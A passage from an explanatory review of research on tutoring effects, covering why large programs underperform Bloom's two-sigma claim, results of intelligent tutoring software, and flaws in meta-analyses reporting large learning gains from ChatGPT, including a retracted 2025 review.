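Nintil accepts that tutoring in general does not raise scores by two standard deviations, but argues that very good tutors probably can. The trials do not rule this out, because one can't infer much about the best tutors from an average. But a school system that hires hundreds of tutors will get mostly ordinary ones, and people usually quote Bloom's claim as a promise of what tutoring would do for everyone.

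### Why large programs do worse

The average of 0.42 SD is itself too optimistic for most school systems, since 59 percent of the trials that Kraft and colleagues collected were of programs with fewer than 100 students. Larger programs had much smaller effects:

| Students tutored | Average effect | Average student rises to | US public school students in districts that would need a program this size |
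|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 0.55 SD | 71st percentile | 1% |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD | 63rd percentile | 8% |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD | 60th percentile | 15% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD | 56th percentile | 76% |

The last column assumes that each district tutors 28 percent of its students, the average among districts with intensive tutoring. Most of the evidence therefore comes from programs sized for districts that enroll about one in a hundred students. Among American programs evaluated with standardized tests, Kraft and colleagues found an average effect of 0.21 SD for programs with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for larger ones. The 0.16 SD figure is uncertain because only nine trials in the entire collection had 1,000 or more tutored students.

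The largest programs planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring per student, compared with 39 hours in programs with 100 to 399 students, and were less likely to offer one-to-one sessions. But when Kraft and colleagues adjusted for these and many other differences, including the type of test, the relationship between program size and effect weakened by only about 30 percent.

Small programs also served more English learners and students in special education than large ones, and these students may have had more to gain from individual help. As a program expands, it takes in students who need that help less.

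Part of the decline may also be statistical. Effect sizes are larger when students' scores are close together, and small programs may select a narrower range of students. Publication bias could also contribute, but the evidence for it is mixed. Trials in peer-reviewed journals found an average effect of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD in other reports, which may be a sign of bias. But the other reports are also more recent, and two other checks for missing or manipulated results found almost no problems.

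The remaining factor is the quality of the teaching, which few trials measured. Schwartz (2025) notes in *Why Hasn't Tutoring Been More Effective?* that finding 10 strong tutors is easier than finding 100. Coordination is also harder when tutors work in dozens of schools and must talk to hundreds of teachers.

The decline was smaller when programs followed the usual recommendations, which are to tutor in person, at school, during school hours, at least three times a week, with no more than three students per tutor, for at least 15 hours in total and with a set curriculum. Among these programs, those with 100 to 399 students had effects 18 percent smaller than those with fewer than 100, compared with 42 percent smaller in the full collection. Only one of the largest programs in the collection followed all the recommendations, so it is still unclear whether they would limit the decline in a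 very large program.

One-to-one teaching seems less important than Bloom's followers assume. The average effect was 0.43 SD with one student per tutor, 0.41 with two, 0.30 with three and 0.34 with four. These averages come from different programs, so other differences between the programs may have affected them. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, a Stanford review of work published since 2021, reports that one-to-one tutoring often does best in experiments but small groups can also work.

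The effect of tutoring depends heavily on how it is delivered. Between 2008 and 2012, four large school districts, including Chicago, bought private tutoring for disadvantaged students at $1,100 to $2,000 per student. The districts paid per student rather than per tutor, so most companies taught several children at once, usually outside school hours. Students averaged half an hour of tutoring a week, and many skipped sessions. Scores rose only in Chicago, and by just 0.06 standard deviations, according to Education Next.

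Some of Chicago's most disadvantaged high schools hired Saga Education, whose tutors had 100 hours of training and worked with two students at a time. Students had 45 minutes of tutoring every day as part of their timetable. Each session began with warm-up problems, followed by work chosen for the two students and a short quiz. In a 2021 evaluation cited by Education Next, Jonathan Guryan and colleagues found that the tutoring raised math scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations, doubling or tripling what students normally learned in a year. It cost $3,500 to $4,300 per student.

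Saga later tried a cheaper version in which students spent alternate days on math software. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial of more than 4,000 students in two large districts (*Can Technology Facilitate Scale?*, 2024). K-12 Dive reported that the change cut costs by a third and halved the number of tutors needed without making the program less effective.

### Tutoring after the pandemic

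The pandemic led to the largest test of tutoring so far. Congress gave schools $190 billion in recovery money, and states and districts spent at least $3 billion of it on tutoring. Researchers and officials recommended "high-dosage" programs with at least three sessions a week. According to Chalkbeat's *The rise, fall — and possible future — of high-dosage tutoring* (2026), widely shared research summaries suggested that regular tutoring during the school day might lift an average student to the 65th percentile.

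The first results were far below that. Nashville tutored more than 4,000 students, mostly with its own teachers, and had little trouble with attendance. Reading scores rose by 0.09 SD and math scores did not rise. Across eight other American districts, which tutored 12,000 students, the average effects were 0.03 SD in math and 0.07 SD in reading, too small to distinguish from zero. England's National Tutoring Programme raised primary school students' scores by 0.06 SD in math and 0.03 SD in English, but 14- to 16-year-olds did not gain. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant effect from its program. Kraft and colleagues, who summarize these evaluations, note that none was a randomized trial. Students who need a tutor may be falling behind in ways that statistical adjustment misses, which would make tutoring look worse than it is.

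Randomized trials have since found similar results. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) covers 17,330 randomly assigned students in eight American school systems during the 2023–24 school year. In its preliminary figures, students who took part in tutoring gained 0.06 to 0.09 SD. The effect on everyone offered tutoring must be smaller. A standard version with three or four students per tutor cost about $2,000 per student and raised scores by 0.055 SD, while a $1,200 version raised them by 0.085 SD. The cheaper version usually combined larger groups with software, and in one district it had no human tutor.

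Bhatt and colleagues attribute the small gains to too little tutoring. Students in the eight school systems they studied received between 631 and 2,287 minutes over the year, compared with 2,030 to 4,940 minutes in the original Saga trials. Schools had too many other demands on the school day, and most delivered less than the modest amount they had planned. The researchers calculate that students learned about as much per minute as Saga's had, so more minutes should produce larger gains.

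This is a plausible explanation, and the results from New Mexico support it. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) reports that students in one district there received more than 2,000 minutes of tutoring a year and gained about 3.5 months of learning, the largest effect in the study it describes. But the number of minutes was not randomly assigned, and school systems that delivered more tutoring may also have had better tutors or better-run schools. Bhatt and colleagues also drew their trend lines so that zero minutes gives zero gain, which is reasonable but makes the relationship look steadier than eight scattered results can show.

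*Beyond the One-Teacher Model* (Huffaker, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found no overall effect from tutoring by teaching assistants in two randomized trials with young children, one in reading and one in math. On average, students got about 30 percent of the recommended reading sessions and 36 percent of the math sessions. Schwartz reports that in the math trial, nearly half of the children who should have had tutoring never received any because administrators had not told their teachers.

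The two programs failed in different ways. In math, scores rose where children got at least half of their sessions, and rose further with more. In reading, extra sessions made no difference on average. Only children who started with low scores improved, probably because the program began everyone with the most basic letter-sound skills and few of the other children reached material that was new to them. The math tutors could skip lessons that a child did not need. These results give some support to adapting lessons to what students already know, but the comparison is only suggestive because the subjects and many of the children were different.

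*Lessons from a Failed Texas Tutoring Program*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, describes a district that planned tutoring sessions five days a week. However, 81 percent of the students attended on three days or fewer, and most of them met a different tutor every time. Frequent absences, slow background checks and clashes with other lessons all reduced the hours of tutoring.

Schools are much more positive. The National Student Support Accelerator reports that in a federal survey for 2024–25, 42 percent of American public schools said they offered high-dosage tutoring, and 91 percent of those rated it at least moderately effective. Staff can see that tutored students improve, but not how much they would have improved without a tutor. The same doubt applies to the teachers' impressions that companies selling AI tutors often quote.

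### What Bloom got right

Bloom was right that tutoring is one of the more effective things a school can do. Nickow and colleagues point out that in a 2017 meta-analysis of programs for disadvantaged students, tutoring had the largest average effect of 14 types of intervention, at 0.36 SD. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) reports an average effect of 0.06 SD across 141 large trials of all kinds of school programs in Britain and the United States. Kraft and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.16 SD for large American tutoring programs, more than twice that average. The post-pandemic tutoring programs, however, were no better, or only slightly better, than the average program in those trials.

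Matthew Kraft, who had argued for expanding tutoring, told Chalkbeat that he still thinks more individual teaching is the right goal, but that if he could make the case again, he would be "more conservative about the effects that we might expect". Monica Bhatt, who led the trials in eight school systems, said that districts had spent less per student than the early programs did and that their students learned less as a result.

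The results of human tutoring are a better target for AI tutors than two sigma. Von Hippel suggests aiming for a third of a standard deviation on a broad test, and thinks that achieving this cheaply for large numbers of students would be "a huge triumph". A computer avoids some of the problems that have held back large tutoring programs, because it needs no background check and can be available at any hour. But it cannot make room in the school day or ensure that students turn up, and those two problems were the main reasons students in the recent trials got so little tutoring. It may also lack the relationship between student and tutor, which Nickow and colleagues list as one possible reason tutoring works, along with extra time, lessons at the right level and quick feedback.

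The mastery-learning results may be the most useful part of the Chicago experiments for software designers. Students in that group got more than half of the two-sigma gain from quizzes, corrections and retests, without a tutor. Computers can mark quizzes, explain mistakes and set new quizzes cheaply, and tutoring programs were doing so long before chatbots. However, other studies of mastery learning have found much smaller gains, especially on standardized tests.

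## How well did tutoring software work before chatbots?

Tutoring software built before chatbots raised scores on tests that matched its lessons by an average of about 0.7 standard deviations (SD). On standardized tests, the average gain was only 0.13 SD, although the best results from large school trials were close to 0.2 SD. Some researchers concluded that the software was as good as a human tutor, or better, but that conclusion depends heavily on which studies and tests they compared.

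### How an intelligent tutoring system works

The first teaching programs in schools, in the 1960s, showed students a short block of material, asked a question and told them at once whether they were right. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers began to build intelligent tutoring systems, which also help students while they work on a problem. According to Kulik and Fletcher, these systems usually have four parts. A model of the subject contains the rules an expert would use to solve the problems. A model of the student keeps a running estimate of which rules that student has learned. A set of teaching rules determines when to give a hint and which problem comes next, and an interface lets the student enter each step of the work.

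The most widely used system was Cognitive Tutor, a math program sold by Carnegie Learning. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper report in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that by 2010, more than 500,000 students in about 2,600 American schools had taken courses built around it. Students typically spent two class periods a week on the software and three with their teacher. The program's model of algebra covers common mistakes as well as correct methods.

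Suppose a student has to solve 4x + 6 = 2x + 18. The answer is 6, but the student adds 2x to the left side instead of subtracting it. This gives 6x + 6 = 18, then 6x = 12, and then x = 2.

With a program that checks only answers, the student does all this on paper and types in 2. The program marks it wrong and perhaps offers a general hint, such as to collect the x terms on one side. The student has already tried that, so the hint may not help. A programmer could write a special message for anyone who enters 2, but a student who also makes an arithmetic mistake will get a different number.

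With a program that checks each step, the student types the first line, 6x + 6 = 18. The program compares it with the lines that correct methods and known mistakes would produce. It identifies the mistake, marks the line wrong and can prompt the student to work out what to subtract from both sides to remove 2x from the right. The student changes the line to 2x + 6 = 18 and solves the rest without help.

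Checking steps also improves the program's model of the student. The steps show that this student can subtract 6 and divide by 2 but has trouble moving x terms, which a wrong answer alone would not show. Using a method called knowledge tracing, the program updates its estimate of how well the student knows each skill, and may then choose another problem with x on both sides.

All this works only if designers can predict the steps. VanLehn (2012) illustrates the limit with two essay questions in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*. A system can check whether an essay on why the sky is blue explains how the atmosphere affects shorter wavelengths of light. For an essay on why the blues are popular, it could help only with grammar and spelling, because nobody can list the good arguments in advance. Writing such a system is also expensive, though adding another student costs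 almost nothing.

### Answers, steps and conversation

Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, published the best-known comparison of tutoring methods in 2011. Researchers then widely believed that answer-checking programs raised scores by 0.3 SD, intelligent tutoring systems by 1.0 and human tutors by 2.0. VanLehn compared each with teaching of the same content without a tutor, and got a different pattern:

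| Kind of tutoring | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checks answers | 165 | 0.31 SD |
| Checks steps | 28 | 0.76 SD |
| Discusses the reasoning behind steps | 26 | 0.40 SD |
| Human tutor | 10 | 0.79 SD |

Tutoring software that checks each step of a student's work seems to be much better than software that checks only the final answer, but only two experiments compared them directly. The average difference was 0.40 standard deviations, and only one of the two differences was statistically reliable.

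The low figure in the third row is surprising, because a program that discusses a student's reasoning ought to teach at least as well as one that only checks steps. Kulik and Fletcher think the comparison groups explain it. In several of these experiments, the control students read text taken from the tutoring program or watched recordings of other students using it, so they got most of the same explanations. When the control group had ordinary teaching instead, the two kinds of program did about equally well (0.63 SD for discussing reasoning and 0.60 for checking steps).

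Discussion was ahead by an average of 0.16 SD in VanLehn's 11 direct comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. He proposed that tutoring stops improving once it gives help on every step. If he is right, an AI tutor that can discuss each line of algebra at greater length won't necessarily teach more.

### The main reviews

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found in 2013 that tutoring software had almost no benefit in school mathematics. Their 2014 paper, *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems*, found a larger benefit in colleges. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of both schools and colleges. Kulik and Fletcher did the same and reported the largest overall effect.

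| Review | What it pooled | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| VanLehn | 54 comparisons with untutored students, 28 of them for step-checking systems | 0.58 SD (0.76 for step-checking) |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | 31 samples of school math students, compared with ordinary classes | 0.01 to 0.09 SD |
| Cooper and Steenbergen-Hu | 39 college studies with various control groups | about 0.35 SD |
| Ma and colleagues | 107 comparisons with various control groups | 0.43 SD |
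| Kulik and Fletcher | 50 evaluations, compared with ordinary teaching | 0.66 SD (median) |

With these effects, an average student would end up anywhere from the 50th percentile, which is no improvement, to the 78th. Several factors contribute to this large difference.

### Why the reviews disagree

The measured effect of tutoring software depends most on the kind of test. In Kulik and Fletcher's collection, the average effect was 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used tests written locally, often by the researchers, and 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardized tests. Differences between the programs don't fully explain this gap. In a 1997 study of an early Cognitive Tutor, the same students gained 0.99 SD on problem-solving tests designed for the course and 0.36 SD on standardized multiple-choice tests.

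Kulik and Fletcher defend the local tests. They excluded any that reused questions from the lessons, and they argue that standardized tests often miss the problem-solving skills the software was meant to teach. That is fair, and a school that cares about those skills should look at both results. But a state that judges schools by standardized tests should expect a gain close to 0.13 SD, which is about what Kraft found for school programs in general.

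Test type doesn't fully explain the gap between the two reviews. Even on course grades, pass rates and specially designed tests, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect of only about 0.2 SD. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement over which programs and studies should count. Kulik and Fletcher say the 2013 review included answer-checking programs and studies in which the two groups had very different scores at the start. Their own rules excluded about 500 of 550 candidate reports.

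The measured benefit also depends heavily on the control group. In the college studies, students who used the software scored 0.86 SD higher than students who had no teaching, 0.37 SD higher than those with ordinary teaching, and 0.25 SD lower than those with human tutors. Kulik and Fletcher found an average advantage of only 0.18 SD over students who read or watched material from the tutoring program. Good explanations may therefore account for much of the benefit, even when they are not tailored to the student.

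Short studies also report larger effects. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average of 0.26 SD when students used the software for less than a school year, and −0.01 SD when they used it for a year or more. The novelty may wear off, but short studies are also more likely to use narrow tests. When Kulik and Fletcher compared studies with the same type of test, they found no significant effect of length or of anything else they examined. But only nine of their studies used standardized tests, so they could easily have missed an effect in that group.

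Researchers who test their own software have more influence over the result, since they choose the test and often help run the lessons. The old belief that intelligent tutors raise scores by 1.0 standard deviation came largely from a summary by Cognitive Tutor's developers. From one study, they counted the gain on local tests but left out the smaller gain on standardized tests. From another, they counted the results of a teacher who knew the software well but left out the results of two teachers who were new to it.

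A team at the University of Split in Croatia ran four of the studies in Kulik and Fletcher's review, all testing its own system, with an average effect of 0.98 SD. But in early reports from Carnegie Learning, three of five samples did worse with the company's own software, one did better and one did the same. In Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review, journal studies averaged 0.30 SD and other reports −0.01 SD, which suggests that publication bias may be as much of a problem as developers' enthusiasm.

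### Good and bad use of the same software

Whether the software works at all can depend on how well a school uses it. In the study with teachers of differing experience, students of the teacher who knew the program gained 0.96 SD, while students of the two teachers new to it lost 0.23 SD. The new users treated the computer as a substitute teacher and marked papers while the class worked. The experienced teacher walked around the room, helping students who were stuck and giving others harder questions.

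Technical faults can have a similar effect. In a one-hour experiment with a programming tutor, students sometimes waited a minute for a response on the first day, and they gained nothing. After the researchers fixed the delays, students gained 0.31 SD on the second day. At the US Naval Academy, a physics tutor called Andes raised exam scores by 0.21 SD in its first year. After its developers fixed bugs and added problems, the average gain rose to 0.57 SD.

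Kulik and Fletcher excluded results from implementations they considered seriously flawed. This makes sense for estimating what the software can do when everything works. But a school deciding whether to buy it also needs to know how often things go wrong, and the median of 0.66 SD leaves out some of those cases. The median also gives an evaluation with 24 students as much weight as one with 9,840. When Kulik and Fletcher gave larger studies more weight, the average fell to 0.50 SD.

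The smallest of these evaluations had the most impressive result. The DARPA Digital Tutor, built for the US military's research agency, taught Navy recruits to maintain computer systems. In the first evaluation, recruits who had spent eight weeks with it scored 1.97 SD higher than recruits from a 17-week classroom course. In the second, recruits who had spent 16 weeks with it scored 3.18 SD higher than recruits from a 35-week course.

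Software has passed Bloom's two-sigma mark at least once. The tests included a four-hour written exam and an oral exam before a review board, so the result is hard to dismiss as coaching for a quiz. But the two evaluations together had only 64 participants, all in full-time job training, and Fletcher led both. The next-highest effect in the review was 1.23 SD, and no school program came near the Navy's results.

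### Was the software as good as a human tutor?

In his summary, VanLehn says that intelligent tutoring systems are "nearly as effective as human tutoring", comparing an average of 0.76 SD for the systems with 0.79 SD for human tutors. But the 0.76 applies only to systems that check each step of a student's work. All the systems he classed as intelligent, including those that discussed the student's reasoning, averaged 0.58 SD.

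The ranking of human tutors above step-checking software is not very secure, because the human average comes from just ten comparisons. One of them is Joanne Anania's dissertation, which supplied half of Bloom's evidence for his two-sigma claim. Without it, the human average falls to 0.68 SD, below the average for step-checking software.

The two averages also come from different experiments, with different students and tests. VanLehn found ten experiments that compared human tutors with step-checking software directly. The humans were ahead by 0.21 SD on average, but only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable. Human tutors were ahead by 0.25 SD in the college review and by 0.11 SD in the review by Ma and colleagues, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The three reviews overlap, so their results are not independent, but together they suggest that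 human tutors had a modest advantage, though even 0.2 SD would be worthwhile by the standards of school programs.

Kulik and Fletcher go further than VanLehn and conclude that software has overtaken human tutors, since its median effect of 0.66 SD is higher than the 0.40 SD typical of human tutoring programs. But most of their software studies used local tests. The 1982 meta-analysis of human tutoring reported results for both kinds of test, which allows a fairer comparison:

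| | Local or narrow tests | Standardized tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring, 1982 meta-analysis | 0.84 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Intelligent tutoring systems, Kulik and Fletcher | 0.73 SD | 0.13 SD |

Human tutoring does better on both, even though many of the tutors in the 1982 studies were schoolchildren. The programs taught different subjects in different decades, so the size of the gap means little. But the comparison does show that the software's apparent lead could come entirely from the choice of tests.

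Still, programs with so little ability to interpret language came surprisingly close, partly because human tutors do less than people imagine. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews studies that recorded tutors at work. Most tutors followed a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard and moved on after two or three correct answers. They rarely asked questions that would reveal a misconception, and when researchers told them about a student's misconceptions, they usually taught no differently and no better.

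Tutors improved when researchers told them which correct ideas a student had not yet learned. Tutoring software records roughly the same information in its model of the student. However, tutors who worked with the same student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who rotated among students.

Students made little use of the chance to ask a human tutor anything they wanted. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students asked only about three substantial questions an hour. How much a tutor's expertise matters is also still debated, according to *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025).

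Human tutors may have a bigger advantage in schools than in these experiments. VanLehn notes that human tutors are especially good at keeping students engaged, and that students often stop paying attention in classrooms but almost always do the task in laboratory studies. Human tutors in those studies therefore have little chance to use that skill.

### The large school trials

RAND, a research organization, ran the largest trial of Cognitive Tutor's algebra course. It randomly assigned schools to adopt the course or keep their existing one, and tested nearly 10,000 students in each of two years. The second year had a new group of students, so any improvement over the first year could not come from students using the software for longer.

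In the first year, scores in the Cognitive Tutor schools were 0.06 SD lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second year, high school students gained about 0.20 SD, according to a summary by the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Middle schools had no significant gain in either year.

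The Institute's summary treats the second-year result as a real effect, but the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016) lists neither year's high school result as statistically significant. The two may have used different calculations, and since they disagree, the result is probably close to the usual five percent threshold. The estimate is also imprecise because the trial included only 73 high schools.

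If the improvement was real, the obvious explanation is that teachers had learned how to use the course. The computer logs suggest that they did not do this by following its design more closely. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, found that students often moved on to new sections without mastering the previous ones, although the software is designed around mastery. This happened more in the second year, when the gains were larger. Perhaps teachers had learned when to overrule the program so that students could keep up with the class. Fisher (2013), who discussed the trial for the Christensen Institute, could not firmly explain the difference between the years either.

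The trial also tested more than software. Cognitive Tutor schools got new textbooks, a different way of teaching and four days of training for each teacher, and students were supposed to spend only two days a week at the computer. Any of these could have contributed to the gain. In an earlier trial of the company's geometry course, with 699 students, those who took the course scored 0.19 SD lower than those in ordinary classes.

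ASSISTments, a free homework tool developed at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, required much less of schools. Teachers could keep their own textbooks and assign the usual problems. Students entered their answers online, found out immediately whether they were right, and could get hints on some problems. Teachers got a report on which problems the class had found difficult. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) tested the tool with seventh graders in 43 schools in Maine, where the state already provided laptops. Students in schools using ASSISTments scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardized math test at the end of the year.

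This effect is about as large as Cognitive Tutor's best result, although ASSISTments mostly checked answers. It may have worked partly because teachers could spend class time on the problems students had got wrong instead of going through all the homework. The control students did their homework as usual and generally had to wait for feedback, so the trial does not show that ASSISTments would do better than other software that marks answers immediately.

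A second trial began in 63 North Carolina schools in 2018. The pandemic closed the schools in spring 2020, before the final tests, so the researchers had to rely on state tests that students took a year later. Feng, Huang and Collins (2023), in *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*, report that students whose schools had used the tool in seventh grade did better in eighth grade. It is encouraging that a benefit could last that long, but a follow-up analysis done after the original plan failed is weaker evidence than a completed replication would have been.

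A tutoring program with a good average effect may still help more on some problems than on others. In *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, Sales, Prihar and colleagues reexamined the test papers from trials of Cognitive Tutor and ASSISTments and found that the effects of both programs varied from one problem to another. A test with a different selection of algebra problems could therefore have made either program look better or worse.

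## Can the large gains reported for ChatGPT be trusted?

Researchers began testing ChatGPT on students soon after its release in November 2022. By 2025, reviewers who pooled the results had reported average gains of 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations (SD), more than the older tutoring software had achieved. These figures are probably much too high. In many of the studies, the ChatGPT group got help that the control group did not, and in some they could use ChatGPT during the final test. A journal has since retracted the most popular review. More careful reviews have found a gain of about 0.5 SD in math and no clear gain in programming.

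### The retracted review

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a journal in the same group as *Nature*. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 SD, enough to move an average student to the 81st percentile. They also reported gains of about 0.46 SD in higher-order thinking and in students' perceptions of their learning. They suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities. According to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), the paper received 492,000 views and 270 citations in a year.

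The journal retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on April 22, 2026. The notice, quoted in 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), refers only to "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. It adds that Wang and Fan had not responded to letters about the retraction.

In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway had already reported many mistakes in the numbers that Wang and Fan copied from the original studies, and had asked the journal to consider a retraction. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) summarizes their other objections. They said that Wang and Fan gave inconsistent counts of the studies they had included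 and did not weight them properly, and that Wang and Fan's chart of the results pointed to an average of about 0.5 SD, not 0.867.

Some of the 51 articles should not have been included. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) found that one article appeared twice, one had been retracted, one did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and one was itself a meta-analysis. In two more, students never used ChatGPT; someone else had used it to prepare their materials.

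Wang and Fan stopped collecting studies only 27 months after ChatGPT's release, which should have made readers suspicious. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who criticized their paper soon after it appeared, told 404 Media that a decent study takes many months to set up and usually a year or more to publish. In 33 of the studies Wang and Fan collected, the ChatGPT group had fewer than 35 students.

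### Reviews that still stand

A similar review, *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), remains in print. It covered 69 articles, mostly about university students, and pooled 62 of them to get an average effect of 0.70 SD. The retraction of Wang and Fan's review does not discredit this result, since the editor's concerns were about their analysis. But the two reviews are not independent. They share 31 articles, and Tuomi noticed that Wang and Fan used the same search terms as Deng and colleagues, including the spelling mistakes.

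Other reviewers got very different averages. *Can ChatGPT as a generative AI tool enhance university student academic achievement?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked only at universities, while *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) also included schools. Zhang's *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* pooled studies of any generative AI tool. The 2026 conference paper *Does Artificial Intelligence-Powered Educational Agents Affect Students' Learning?* covered AI "agents" that teach or give feedback.

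| Review | What it pooled | Average effect | Average student rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 52 studies of generative AI | 1.19 SD | 88th percentile |
| Yu and colleagues | Studies of ChatGPT at universities | 0.96 SD | 83rd |
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 studies of ChatGPT | 0.87 SD | 81st |
| Deng and colleagues | 62 studies of ChatGPT | 0.70 SD | 76th |
| Doo and Park | 22 studies of ChatGPT | 0.57 SD | 72nd |
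| 2026 conference paper | 37 studies of AI agents | 0.26 SD | 60th |

All of these averages are positive, but that doesn't settle whether ChatGPT helps, because reviewers who draw on the same pool of studies repeat the same errors. The studies have three common faults: unfair comparisons, poor measures of learning and missing negative results.

### Extra help for the ChatGPT group

Researchers who compare a new technology with ordinary teaching often change the teaching as well, which is now known as the media-comparison problem. The psychologist Richard Clark pointed this out in 1983, when the new technologies included television and early computers. He argued that a medium does not itself affect learning, and that the gains credited to it usually come from different teaching methods or content.

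Lawson and colleagues give the example of students who can use ChatGPT to look things up while solving problems, compared with a control group that has no help. If the ChatGPT group learns more, ChatGPT may be the reason, but a textbook or a search engine might have worked just as well. One study they reviewed, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), avoided this problem. It taught all the students a technique for adjusting images through conversation, either with ChatGPT or with a teacher trained in the same method. Both groups could ask questions, so the main difference was whether ChatGPT or a teacher answered.

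Few of the studies were that careful. Lawson and colleagues checked 63 comparisons from Deng's review to see whether both groups had the same kinds of teaching, the same practice for the final test and the same amount of time:

| | Same for both groups | Different | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods | 11 | 19 | 33 |
| Practice for the test | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Time spent learning | 21 | 4 | 38 |

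The second row leaves out 15 comparisons that did not directly measure learning. Only six of the 63 comparisons clearly passed all three checks, as did three of 46 from Wang and Fan's review. The checks were not especially strict. For instance, if ChatGPT gave students feedback, the control group only had to get some kind of feedback too. Lawson and colleagues also did not count ChatGPT's ability to personalize its answers as an unfair advantage.

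Missing information does not prove that a comparison was unfair, and 43 of the 63 comparisons pass if every unclear case is counted as fair. But where the teaching methods clearly differed, the difference favored the ChatGPT group in 18 of 19 cases, so the resulting errors would not cancel out in a large collection of studies.

The ChatGPT group learned significantly more in 27 of the comparisons from Deng's review. Lawson and colleagues could confirm that the groups were comparable in only one of these, and in two of 18 from Wang and Fan's review. Almost none of the gains can therefore safely be credited to ChatGPT. The evidence doesn't show that unfair comparisons caused the gains, though, because the studies that found no difference were no better controlled.

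Some people would say that this doesn't matter because a medium can make good teaching methods possible, as Robert Kozma argued in a well-known 1991 reply to Clark. If ChatGPT lets a teacher with 30 students give each of them instant feedback, the feedback is part of what the school is buying. This argument is good when the realistic alternative is no feedback, but weaker when a school could get the same benefit from an answer key, homework software or an extra half hour of practice.

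Comparisons with human feedback are a harder test for AI. In *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found an average difference of 0.25 SD in favor of AI. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60 SD, so AI feedback could be slightly worse than a person's or considerably better. AI feedback that only matched a person's would not be a gain of 0.87 SD, but it would still be useful to a school with too few teachers.

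Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, call the reported gains "an effect in search of a cause". They argue that a result can be interpreted only if researchers describe exactly what the ChatGPT group did, describe what the control group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the studies they checked from Deng's review met all three conditions. They also point out that the pooled average could be too low as well as too high. For example, a study in which students merely had access to ChatGPT may be weak evidence about a well-designed tutor.

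### Poor measures of learning

In a study by Moneus and Al-Wasy (2024), one group of students translated a text with ChatGPT, while the control group translated it without any technology. The scores therefore measure how well ChatGPT translates at least as much as how much the students learned. Lawson and colleagues found that students could use ChatGPT in the final test in seven of the 48 comparisons in Deng's review that tested learning directly. The same was true of eight of the 36 such comparisons in Wang and Fan's review. Another 14 comparisons in Deng's review and 10 in Wang and Fan's did not test learning directly, and many of these relied on questionnaires about motivation, confidence or how much students thought they had learned.

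Both papers made claims about learning, although the outcomes they named, "academic performance" in Deng and colleagues and "learning performance" in Wang and Fan, could be read as including work done with AI. Deng and colleagues asked in their title whether ChatGPT enhances learning, and Wang and Fan recommended it to schools on the grounds that it would support learning. Lawson and colleagues reasonably object that a rise in scores while students are using ChatGPT cannot support either claim.

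Even the tests students took without AI help often closely matched what the lesson had taught. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on two large meta-analyses of chatbots and ChatGPT, reports that only 12 percent of the studies used standardized achievement tests and only 10 percent measured something that matters outside the experiment, such as course grades. If narrow tests inflate ChatGPT's effects two to four times, as Kraft found they often do for other school programs, Deng's 0.70 SD would shrink to between 0.18 and 0.35 SD on a broad test, before any correction for the other faults.

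### Missing negative results

Publication bias can greatly inflate an average even if every published study was done honestly. Suppose ChatGPT really raises scores by 0.2 SD, and many researchers test it with 35 students in each group. With groups that small, chance typically shifts the result by about 0.24 SD in either direction, so the difference between groups has to reach about 0.48 SD to be statistically significant. Only about one study in eight would find a significant benefit. If journals published only those studies, the average published effect would be about 0.6 SD, three times the true effect.

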